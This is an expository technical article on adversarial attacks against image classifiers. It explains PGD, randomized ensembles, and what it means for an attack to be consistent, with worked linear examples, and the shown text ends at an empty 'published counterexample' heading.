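# Consistent and inconsistent adversarial attack algorithms, and how inconsistent ones overstate robustness

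## Adversarial perturbations, attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier err. Researchers use attacks to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after each has been attacked. If a damaging change exists and the attack misses it, the reported figure is too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, called an attack consistent if, for every input that the classifier originally labels correctly, it finds a damaging change whenever one exists, and inconsistent otherwise.

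### Classifiers, norms and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes one score for each possible label. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so x holds 3,072 numbers and the classifier computes ten scores. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score, so it is right at x when the score for the correct label y exceeds all the others.

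A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to x. Its size is usually measured in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change δ makes to any single entry of x. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size δ may have in the stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it uses 4/255 for ℓ∞.

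These two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different perturbations, so a robust accuracy means little without its norm and ε. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every one of the 3,072 entries by eight of the 255 brightness steps. Such a perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. With the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can instead put the whole change into one entry and shift it by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out.

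A perturbation is admissible if it stays within the budget and x + δ is still a valid input, for instance an image with no pixel value below 0 or above 1. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) includes both conditions in its definition. Researchers choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same throughout the admissible set, so any prediction other than y counts as an error. For a single classifier, an adversarial perturbation is an admissible one that causes such an error. Researchers usually also assume that the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). Croce and colleagues describe resistance to perturbations this small as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense.

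### True, reported and certified robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the fraction of labelled inputs that a classifier gets right under every admissible perturbation. An image that is classified correctly under a million random perturbations still counts as an error if even one admissible perturbation causes a misclassification. Since δ = 0 is always admissible, true robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on clean inputs.

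Evaluators can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly. The admissible set is a continuum in thousands of dimensions, and a neural network's scores vary too irregularly across it for simple optimization to work. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

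So evaluators run an attack instead. It takes the classifier, a labelled input and a budget, and returns one admissible perturbation; the accuracy on the inputs perturbed in this way is the reported robust accuracy. When the attack succeeds, the matter is settled for that input, since anyone can run the classifier on x + δ and see the error. When it fails there are two possible explanations. Perhaps no adversarial perturbation exists, or perhaps one does and the search went past it. The reported figure counts both cases as robust, and for that reason it can only equal or exceed the true one. (This holds only if the perturbations really are admissible. An attack that oversteps the budget can push the figure below the true value.)

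Certification bounds the true value from the other side. For each wrong label, a verifier asks how far that label's score could rise above the score for y anywhere in the admissible set. Finding the exact maximum is the hard problem again. Many verifiers therefore replace the set of outputs that the network can really produce with a larger, convex one, over which the maximization is easy. The maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. If even this inflated maximum is negative for all wrong labels, no adversarial perturbation exists and the verifier certifies the input. If it comes out positive, nothing follows: the network may be vulnerable there, or the enlargement may have been too generous. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a certificate, thus leaves out some inputs that are in fact robust. Together:

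certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ reported robust accuracy

The gap between the two ends can be wide. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A cheap verifier certified 14% of the inputs and a slower, tighter one 22%. Running the slow one only where the cheap one had failed raised the total to 36%, partly because the slow verifier, used alone, did not converge on some inputs. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%. The true value therefore lies somewhere between 36% and 48%, and these numbers alone cannot place it more exactly. (Maleki and colleagues call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", a phrase that elsewhere usually means the figure from an attack.)

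A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is, so its designers have less reason to look for the fault than they would with a loose verifier, which makes the defence look less robust. Croce and colleagues still based their leaderboard on attacks alone, arguing that the bounds from attacks are typically much tighter than certified ones. That is a fair generalisation, but it does not guarantee a tight bound for any particular defence.

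### Projected gradient descent

A large share of reported robust accuracy figures come from projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued for using PGD, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

The attacker wants an error, but the error itself is a poor guide for a search. It is 0 on one side of the decision boundary and 1 on the other, and flat everywhere else, so its slope gives no hint of which way the boundary lies. PGD maximizes a smooth surrogate loss in its place. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's scores assign to the correct label, which grows as the score for y falls behind the rest. Write l for this loss, η for the step size and δₖ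 for the perturbation after k steps. The attack then repeats

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + η · μ( ∇ₓ l(x + δₖ, y) ) )

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The gradient ∇ₓ l has one entry for each entry of the input, and each gives the rate at which the loss rises when that input entry rises. Training a network uses the gradient with respect to the weights, to bring the loss down; PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the input, to drive the loss up. (The word "descent" survives because the procedure amounts to descent on the negative of the loss.)

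The function μ turns the gradient into the unit-length step, in the chosen norm, that would increase the loss most if the slope at the current point held throughout. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives this step for ℓ∞ as the sign of the gradient, so each entry moves up or down by the full η, however small its slope. For ℓ2, the step is the gradient divided by its length, so entries with steeper slopes move further.

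A step can take the perturbation outside the budget, so the projection Π replaces it with the nearest perturbation inside. In the ℓ∞ case, Π clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, for example, an entry at 7/255 with a positive slope moves to 9/255, and the projection brings it back to 8/255. In the ℓ2 case, Π shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. Practical versions also clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.

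The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single ℓ∞ step of size ε from the clean input. PGD improves on it by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, which helps because the gradient of a neural network's loss changes with the input.

The result also depends on the starting point δ₀. A procedure that only climbs will stop at a nearby peak, and the loss may have many peaks, so PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget. A careful evaluator restarts it several times from different points and keeps the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD does. The evidence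 is strong for each network they tested. They granted, though, that isolated higher peaks might exist, and they warn at the start of their paper that one can "never be certain" that a given attack has found the worst example.

### Randomized ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag defined consistency for randomized ensembles, which can give different answers for the same input. A randomized ensemble, also known as a mixture of classifiers, consists of members f₁ to f_M and fixed probabilities α₁ to α_M that add up to 1. For each prediction, it draws one member, fᵢ with probability αᵢ, and returns that member's label. A traditional ensemble adds up the scores of all its members to give one deterministic answer, so it has to run every member each time. A randomized ensemble runs only one, and Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, count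 this low computational requirement among its main attractions.

Since two calls on the same image can return different labels, there is no longer a plain yes or no to whether the classifier is right at x. Its expected accuracy takes over that role:

L(x, y, α) = the sum of αᵢ over all members fᵢ that are right at x

L is 1 when all members are right and 0 when all are wrong. An admissible perturbation δ is adversarial for the ensemble if it lowers L, so that L(x + δ, y, α) < L(x, y, α). True robust accuracy is the lowest value of L that any admissible perturbation can produce at each input, averaged over the inputs.

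The case for such ensembles came from game theory. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated attack and defence as a game between two players. An attacker can tailor perturbations to a fixed classifier's boundary, and moving the boundary exposes other points. In their toy example, an attacker can push eight points across the boundary of the classifier that does best on clean data. Adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs produced by an attack, blocks five of these attacks but opens four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender instead chooses at random, with equal probability, between the original classifier and a second one designed as the best reply to the attack, two of the old attacks still always succeed, while the other six and three new ones succeed half the time. The expected number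 of successes is then 2 + 3 + 1.5, or 6.5.

Pinot and colleagues then proved that for every deterministic classifier, some randomized ensemble has a lower worst-case risk. The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for perturbing inputs and does not randomize. They also built ensembles of two networks, training the second on adversarial examples against the first, and reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The theorem shows only that a better ensemble exists, so the evidence for these networks depended on the attack used to measure the 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag later showed that this attack had missed many adversarial examples.

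All of this depends on the attacker not knowing which member will answer. The attacker may know the members and their probabilities, and can compute L exactly at any point by running each member once. But the ensemble makes its draw independently of the input, so changing x can't influence the draw or reveal it in advance. The attacker must therefore choose one perturbation to use against every member, and *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that a perturbation that works on one classifier may be ineffective on others. This makes the search much harder. A formula gives the best direction of attack on a single linear classifier, but Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation for a randomized ensemble of linear classifiers is NP-hard.

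A small case shows what L can do. Let an ensemble have two members with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, close to the weights that Dbouk and Shanbhag arrived at in 2022 when they rebuilt the ensembles of Pinot and colleagues and searched for the best setting. L can then take four values:

| f₁ | f₂ | L |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 |
| right | wrong | 0.9 |
| wrong | right | 0.1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

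Suppose both members classify the clean image correctly, so L starts at 1. Any perturbation that leads to one of the lower three rows is adversarial, but the drop in L ranges from 0.1 to 1. Suppose also that one admissible perturbation makes f₁ err, a different one makes f₂ err, and none makes both err. The true value at this image is then 0.1. An attack that returns the perturbation against f₂ has found an adversarial perturbation but gives an estimate of 0.9. If it returns a point between the two perturbations, where both members are still right, the estimate is 1.

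## What it means for an attack to be consistent

In the example ensemble with weights 0.9 and 0.1, one attack returned a perturbation that fooled only f₂, and another returned a point that both members still classified correctly. Both attacks overstated the ensemble's robustness, but only the second result is incompatible with consistency as Dbouk and Shanbhag define it, because that attack returned no adversarial perturbation.

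### The definition, clause by clause

Their Definition 3.1 is the condition for an adversarial perturbation from the previous section, L(x + δ, y, α) < L(x, y, α). Definition 3.2 builds on it. Write δ_A for the perturbation that an attack A returns. The attack is consistent if the following holds:

if L(x, y, α) = 1 and some δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε is adversarial, then δ_A is adversarial.

The condition L(x, y, α) = 1 means that every member classifies the clean input correctly. (All the probabilities αᵢ are positive, since a member that is never drawn can be left out of the ensemble.) Expected accuracy therefore starts at its maximum, and a perturbation lowers it whenever at least one member errs. So an adversarial perturbation for the ensemble exists exactly when one exists for at least one member. If the ensemble has only one member, the definition reduces to the ordinary case, where the attack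 must produce an error whenever the classifier is right on the clean input and some perturbation within the budget causes an error.

The second condition, that some adversarial perturbation exists, means that a consistent attack may return anything on robust inputs. It also means that if all members classify the clean input correctly and a consistent attack returns a perturbation that is not adversarial, then no adversarial perturbation exists. Ordinary attacks give no such assurance, as *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) points out. A consistent attack could therefore serve as a complete verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial perturbation or proves that none exists. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard for neural networks, so no polynomial-time attack can be consistent for all networks unless P = NP.

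A consistent attack must return an adversarial perturbation, but not necessarily the best one. Dbouk and Shanbhag describe the attacker's goal as minimizing L, but their definition requires only a strict drop. For example, an attack on the 0.9/0.1 ensemble could target f₂ whenever f₂ can err within the budget, and f₁ only otherwise. If it always finds an adversarial perturbation when one exists, it is consistent, yet it gives a value of 0.9 at the image where the true value is 0.1. At a vulnerable input, consistency guarantees only a drop at least as large as the smallest αᵢ.

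Consistency requires so little because finding the best perturbation is NP-hard, even for linear members. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a short argument for this. The members are linear, equally weighted and have no bias terms, and the attacked input is x = 0 with label +1. The attacker wants a perturbation τ whose inner product with the members' weight vectors is negative for as many members as possible. If the weight vectors are treated as data points and τ as a linear classifier, the attacker is looking for the linear classifier that gets the most points right, a problem long known to be NP-hard. Finding some adversarial perturbation for linear members, starting from L = 1, takes only one distance calculation per member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues have since proposed two further, more demanding properties, effectiveness and maximality.

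### Inputs on which a member already errs

If a member misclassifies the clean input, L is below 1 and the definition requires nothing of the attack. An attack could return δ = 0 on all such inputs and still be consistent. For a single classifier this makes no difference, because L is then 0 and cannot fall further. With several members, L may be strictly between 0 and 1, so an attack may be able to lower it further.

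These mixed inputs are also harder to attack, since a perturbation can correct one member while fooling another. Suppose that in the 0.9/0.1 ensemble f₁ is wrong on the clean image and f₂ is right, so L = 0.1. A perturbation that fools f₂ but corrects f₁ raises L to 0.9. To lower L, the attacker has to fool f₂ while keeping f₁ wrong, whereas from L = 1 it was enough to fool any member.

Dbouk and Shanbhag consider the condition L = 1 "not too restrictive" because deep networks are usually very accurate on clean data. Their own ensembles support this only in part. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the two members they trained for the ℓ2 norm had clean accuracies of 93% and 91%, so the condition excludes between 9% and 16% of the test images, depending on how much the members' errors overlap. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, the accuracies were 76% and 78%, so it excludes between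 24% and 46%. On ImageNet with the same norm, they were 52% and 56%, so it excludes at least 48%. Both members misclassify some of the excluded images, which leaves nothing to attack. But on CIFAR-10, given these accuracies, one member could be right and the other wrong on anywhere from 2% to 46% of the images. Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, so the definition covers the smallest share of images for the models whose robustness interests researchers most.

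### Every case against some case

Consistency is a claim about every classifier and input in a class. Definition 3.2 begins with a given ensemble, input and budget, so one could read it as describing a single case, but the proofs in the same paper require the broader reading. To show that their own attack, ARC, is consistent for ensembles of binary linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that it succeeds for all such ensembles, all norms with p ≥ 1, all budgets, and all labelled inputs with L = 1 where success is possible.

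An attack is inconsistent for a class of ensembles if there is at least one ensemble in the class, one labelled input and one budget for which every member classifies the input correctly and an adversarial perturbation exists, but the attack's output is not adversarial. Dbouk and Shanbhag make the stronger claim that an inconsistent algorithm "will fail" to find a perturbation under these conditions and will give an overly optimistic estimate of robustness. That is true in the case that makes the attack inconsistent, but on another ensemble the same attack may succeed wherever an adversarial perturbation exists, and the accuracy it reports may be exact.

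An inconsistent attack can give a much better estimate of robust accuracy than a consistent one. Suppose both members of the 0.9/0.1 ensemble classify all 1,000 test images correctly, and each image has a perturbation that fools both members, so the true robust accuracy is 0. An attack that fools neither member on one image but finds the worst perturbation for the other 999 is inconsistent, yet it reports 0.1%. A consistent attack that fools only f₂ on every image reports 90%. Proving that an attack is inconsistent therefore shows that an overestimate is possible, but its size for a particular defence has to be measured.

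Whether an attack is consistent depends on the class of classifiers as well as the attack. A counterexample for one class is also a counterexample for any larger class that contains it, so two linear classifiers are enough to refute consistency for differentiable classifiers in general. A proof of consistency, however, carries over only to smaller classes within the one it covers. Dbouk and Shanbhag's proof for ARC covers ensembles with linear members and does not extend to ensembles of deep networks, though they use ARC on these too.

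### Attacks with random starts

PGD with a random starting point may return different perturbations on different runs, and the definition does not specify what it means for such an attack to "find" one. Requiring only a positive probability of success would be too weak. Suppose the members' scores are continuous and the wrong label has the highest score by a clear margin at x + δ. Then all perturbations close enough to δ are also adversarial, and a perturbation drawn uniformly from the budget has a positive chance of being one of them, so random guessing would count as consistent.

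That chance can be extremely small. For example, a linear classifier might take inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 entries, and have its decision boundary half the ℓ2 budget away from the input. In so many dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball is close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary. A random point within the budget therefore has a probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of landing beyond the boundary, whereas a single gradient step can cross it.

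A randomized attack is therefore most naturally called consistent if it succeeds with probability one over its own random draws. A finite number of restarts cannot make an inconsistent attack consistent, because if one run misses with probability r, then n independent runs all miss with probability rⁿ, which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. An attack can still be consistent if the starting points from which it fails have total probability zero. Dbouk and Shanbhag's counterexample to PGD on the members' average loss assumes a start on one particular plane, which a uniformly random start almost surely avoids. Strictly, the example shows that PGD is inconsistent when it starts on that plane, for instance at δ = 0. Showing the same for the randomized version needs a further argument.

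### An attack that does nothing and one that tries everything

The simplest attack returns δ = 0 for every input. It never lowers L, so it is inconsistent for any class that contains at least one vulnerable classifier, and the robust accuracy it reports is the accuracy on clean data. It is consistent for a class with no vulnerable classifiers, such as those that assign the same label to every input, because there are no adversarial examples to find. An attack's failure to find an adversarial example against a truly robust model is therefore no evidence of whether the attack is consistent.

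At the other extreme, an attacker can try every admissible perturbation, provided there are finitely many. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that this is a reasonable assumption for digital images, whose pixels take whole values from 0 to 255. Exhaustive search is consistent for every classifier and also returns the best perturbation, but it usually takes too much computation. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each entry of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates. Huang and colleagues call exploring a region in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical", and they propose a search through the network's layers that keeps the guarantee under additional assumptions.

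The guarantee also holds only for the finite set. If the classifier accepts real-valued inputs, an adversarial perturbation may lie between two grid points that the classifier labels correctly, and a search of the grid will miss it. The search is therefore consistent for 8-bit images but not for real-valued ones.

### A single linear classifier

For one binary linear classifier, a single step does everything that exhaustive search does. Let f(x) = wᵀx + b, with labels +1 and −1. The classifier predicts +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 otherwise, so, leaving ties aside, it is right when the product y f(x) is positive. A perturbation changes this product to

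y f(x + δ) = y f(x) + y wᵀδ

and the attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality limits how far it can go: |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p. Here p is the norm that measures perturbations, and q is its dual, the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of 2 is 2, and the dual of ∞ is 1.

To reach the decision boundary, where f is zero, a perturbation needs wᵀδ = −f(x). By the inequality, its size must then be at least

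ζ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

This bound is in fact the distance to the boundary, because one direction attains it. Let g be the vector with entries

gᵢ = −y sgn(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1)

The vector g has p-norm 1. (Since p(q − 1) = q, the p-th powers of the numerators add up to ‖w‖_q^q, and the p-th root of that sum is the denominator.) Its inner product with w is −y‖w‖_q, which has the largest magnitude that Hölder's inequality allows for a vector of p-norm 1. Moving a distance ζ along g therefore reaches the boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag take this formula from a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis.

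Now let the attacker spend the whole budget along g:

y f(x + εg) = y f(x) − ε‖w‖_q = ‖w‖_q (ζ − ε)

No admissible perturbation makes the product lower than the full step εg does. If ζ < ε, this lowest value is negative and the classifier errs. If ζ > ε, it is positive, so no adversarial perturbation exists. If ζ = ε, the step lands on the boundary, and whether that counts as an error depends on the rule for ties. In all three cases, if any admissible perturbation causes an error, the full step does too, so the full-step attack is consistent for the class of single binary linear classifiers.

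For p = ∞, g is −y times the sign of w, and the attack is the fast gradient sign method. For p = 2, g is −y w/‖w‖₂.

For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8, and let x = (0.5, 0.5) have the label +1, so that f(x) = 0.7. The weight vector w = (3, 4) has ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ1 norm 7, so the distance from x to the boundary is 0.7/5 = 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.7/7 = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 0.12, the classifier is robust at x in the ℓ2 norm but vulnerable in the ℓ∞ norm, where the full step (−0.12, −0.12) takes f from 0.7 to −0.14.

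A slightly wrong direction can make an attack inconsistent. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 0.141 and the attacker changes both entries equally. This lowers f by 0.698, which is not quite enough, while a change of the same length along g lowers it by 0.705. The equal change is therefore inconsistent, even though it achieves 99% of the possible drop.

PGD does almost as well as the full step here. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a linear classifier is −yλw, where λ is between 0 and 1 and changes with the input. PGD discards λ when it normalizes the gradient, so every step points along g in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If the attack starts from the clean input, it reaches εg once its steps add up to ε. With a random start in the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, it needs at most eight steps to bring every entry with a nonzero weight to its limit in the direction of g.

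In the ℓ2 norm, a random start leaves a sideways component that each projection shrinks but never removes. Dbouk and Shanbhag use 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget long, for their ℓ2 evaluations on CIFAR-10. From a typical random start, such a run achieves about 99.98% of the largest possible drop. It misses the inputs whose distance to the boundary falls in the last 0.02% of the budget. An evaluator would not notice so small a gap, but it makes the attack inconsistent even for the simplest class of classifiers.

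The valid pixel range causes a more practical difficulty, because Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition bounds only the norm, whereas a perturbation of an image must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can take the full step and clip it, since each entry has its own limit and contributes to f separately. In the ℓ2 norm, the entries share one limit, and clipping leaves part of it unused. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, let x = (0, 0.5) have the label +1, and let ε = 0.3. The full step would lower both entries by 0.212, but x₁ is already at 0, so after clipping f falls only from 0.25 to 0.038. The perturbation (0, −0.3) is admissible and takes f to −0.05, so it changes the prediction. A full step followed by clipping is therefore inconsistent in the ℓ2 norm once the pixel range applies, even for a single linear classifier.

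With more than two labels, each wrong label has its own boundary with the correct one. If only the norm limits the attacker, a linear classifier is vulnerable when the nearest of these boundaries is closer than ε. A consistent attack has to compute the distance to every boundary and step towards the nearest.

### Perturbations that keep the true label

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) uses "consistent" in a different sense, to describe a single perturbation, which it calls an attack. In its setting, a true score s(x) determines the probability of each label, and a model predicts the label. A perturbation δ within the budget is a consistent adversarial attack if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score the same, so that s(x + δ) = s(x). If the true score changes, the attack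 is inconsistent. For example, an attack on a picture of a panda is consistent if the picture still shows a panda but the model now labels it as something else, and inconsistent if the picture now shows some other animal.

The requirement is strict, since a perturbation can shift the score slightly without changing the label. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore present their measures as a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations, and the standard robust error as the upper bound.

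For linear models they obtain an exact condition. Let the true score be w⋆ᵀx and the model's score ŵᵀx, and write p again for the norm of the attack and q for its dual. Keeping the true score means that δ is orthogonal to w⋆. The attacker can then subtract any multiple of w⋆ from ŵ without altering the effect of δ on the model's score, so Hölder's inequality applies to whichever difference has the smallest norm. A consistent perturbation exists if and only if

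ε · min over μ of ‖ŵ − μw⋆‖_q ≥ |ŵᵀx|

Without the restriction, the condition is ε‖ŵ‖_q ≥ |ŵᵀx|, which is the earlier comparison of ζ with ε (up to ties). Setting μ = 0 shows that the restricted condition is never easier to meet than this one. If the model's weights point exactly along the true ones, the minimum is zero and no budget is large enough.

Suppose the true score for the classifier with weights (3, 4) is proportional to x₁ + x₂. In the ℓ2 norm, the smallest difference between (3, 4) and a multiple of (1, 1) is (−0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, whereas (3, 4) has length 5. At the input where f = 0.7, a perturbation that keeps the true score therefore needs a budget of 0.99, seven times the 0.14 that an unrestricted one needs.

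Vilucchio and colleagues define three error rates. The robust error E_rob is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the model's prediction differ from the label. The consistent robust error E_rob^cns allows only perturbations that keep the true score. The consistent boundary error E_bnd^cns also requires that the model was right on the clean input. Since each adds a restriction to the one before,

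0 ≤ E_bnd^cns ≤ E_rob^cns ≤ E_rob

The first two error rates in this chain differ by the model's error on clean data, because δ = 0 keeps the true score and counts every input the model already gets wrong.

For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, E_rob^cns at budget ε equals E_rob at the smaller budget ρε, where ρ is the ratio of the two norms in the existence conditions (0.14 in the example). But requiring consistency gives little protection in high dimensions. Vilucchio and colleagues find that, for a randomly drawn predictor only partly aligned with the truth and every attack norm with p > 1, the probability that a consistent perturbation exists approaches one as the dimension grows with ε fixed.

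An evaluation understates robustness when it counts perturbations that change the correct label, the opposite of what happens when an attack misses adversarial perturbations. The usual robust accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the budget, as Huang and colleagues state openly. Suppose this assumption fails in the running example because the correct label is +1 only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.9. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, the full step moves x from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.41, 0.38). The classifier's prediction changes to −1, and so does the correct label, because the sum is now 0.79. The evaluation records an error even though the classifier is right about the new input. Every adversarial perturbation within this budget changes the correct label in the same way, so the evaluation is too pessimistic about this input whichever one the attack finds.

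The full step is a consistent algorithm in Dbouk and Shanbhag's sense, but here it returns a perturbation that is inconsistent in the sense of Vilucchio and colleagues. A better attack makes this pessimism worse because it finds more of the label-changing perturbations. If the budget is too large, a weak attack may give a nearly correct estimate because its misses offset the spurious errors. A smaller budget or a restriction on the perturbations corrects the pessimism. Image benchmarks use small budgets, so missed perturbations are the main concern there.

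### Consistent surrogate losses

In learning theory, "consistent" has a third meaning, which describes a loss used in training. Training, like PGD, replaces the error with a surrogate loss, here a function φ of the margin y f(x). Adversarial training minimizes the surrogate risk, which is the average of the largest loss within the budget around each input. The loss φ is adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum also has an adversarial error rate that approaches its minimum.

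Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found exactly which losses qualify. Assuming that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing and tends to zero for large margins, it is adversarially consistent if and only if

inf over α of ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0)

A convex loss cannot satisfy this condition, because the average of its values at α and −α is always at least φ(0). This rules out cross-entropy and most other common losses. The ρ-margin loss satisfies the condition. It is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. At α = ρ, the average is therefore ½, while φ(0) is 1.

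A counterexample shows that convex losses are not consistent under attack. Let both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and let the budget be large enough to move any point of the ball to any other. A constant prediction achieves the best possible adversarial error rate, ½. Now let fₙ be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the surrogate risk of fₙ tends to φ(0), the minimum. But the attacker can always move an input to a point with the wrong sign, so the adversarial error rate of fₙ is 1 for every n.

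This distribution is unusual, and convex losses do better on many others. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed that when the data distribution has a density, such a loss is adversarially consistent for it if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. For two classes with normal distributions of equal variance on a line, this holds when ε is less than half the distance between their means. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, showed that for adversarially consistent losses, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk.

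These theorems assume that the largest loss around each input is known, as if a perfect attack had found it. They do not establish which loss to use in an attack, and a loss that is not adversarially consistent can even work better than one that is. For example, suppose PGD attacks the classifier with weights (3, 4) from a clean input where f = 0.7, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15. PGD finds the error if it uses cross-entropy, which is not adversarially consistent. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.5 is adversarially consistent, but it is flat at a margin of 0.7, so its gradient is zero. PGD then stays at the clean input, and the classifier is wrongly judged robust.

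## Why maximizing the average loss of an ensemble is inconsistent

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, and a randomized ensemble has one loss for each member. Since the attacker can't know which member will answer, the usual adaptation of PGD maximizes the expected loss,

E(δ) = the sum of αᵢ l(fᵢ(x + δ), y) over all members

Like L, this average can be computed exactly, without sampling. Dbouk and Shanbhag call the attack adaptive PGD, or APGD, an abbreviation also used for Auto-PGD, a different attack with automatic step sizes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the attack on the expected loss EOL-PGD. The name expected-loss PGD avoids the confusion.

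Maximizing the average loss would work if l were the error itself, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, because E would then equal 1 − L and its maximum would be the best possible attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when a surrogate such as cross-entropy replaces the error. The replacement does no harm for a single linear classifier with two labels, because cross-entropy rises exactly when the classifier moves closer to an error or further into one. But with several members, a perturbation can raise the average loss by bringing every member closer to an error without causing any errors.

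### The gradient for linear members

Let each member be a binary linear classifier fᵢ(x) = wᵢᵀx + bᵢ, with labels +1 and −1. The cross-entropy of a score f is then log(1 + e^(−yf)). Its derivative with respect to f is −y/(1 + e^(yf)), and the gradient of fᵢ with respect to the input is wᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of member i's loss is −yλᵢwᵢ, where

λᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(y fᵢ(x + δ)))

This λᵢ is the probability that member i assigns to the wrong label. It is close to 0 when the member is confidently right, ½ on the decision boundary and close to 1 when the member is confidently wrong. Averaging over the members gives

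∇E = −y Σ αᵢλᵢwᵢ

All the coefficients αᵢλᵢ are positive, so every member influences every step, including members that no admissible perturbation can fool and members that already err at the current perturbation. λᵢ is larger for a member that errs than for one that is right, so the attack keeps trying to increase the loss of members it has already fooled.

### The auxiliary classifier

The weighted sum in this gradient is itself the weight vector of a linear classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this in their Theorem 4.1. For each step k, let the auxiliary classifier have the weight vector

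w̄ₖ = Σ αᵢλᵢwᵢ

with each λᵢ computed at the current perturbation, and any bias at all. The theorem states that step k of expected-loss PGD against the ensemble is identical to a step of ordinary PGD against this auxiliary classifier.

The proof is by induction. Both attacks start from the same δ₀. Suppose they have reached the same perturbation after k − 1 steps. The gradient of the expected loss is −yw̄ₖ, and the gradient of the auxiliary classifier's cross-entropy is −yλ̄w̄ₖ, for some λ̄ between 0 and 1. Because λ̄ is positive and PGD discards the length of the gradient, both attacks take the same step, and the projection leaves them at the same perturbation. The auxiliary classifier's bias affects only λ̄, so it doesn't change the attack.

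The auxiliary classifier need not be a member of the ensemble, and it usually changes from step to step because the λᵢ depend on δ. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this a "fundamental flaw", but the theorem alone doesn't show that the attack fails, so proving inconsistency still requires a counterexample. If all the weight vectors point in similar directions, so does w̄ₖ, and attacking the auxiliary classifier is a good way to attack the members.

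### The published counterexample

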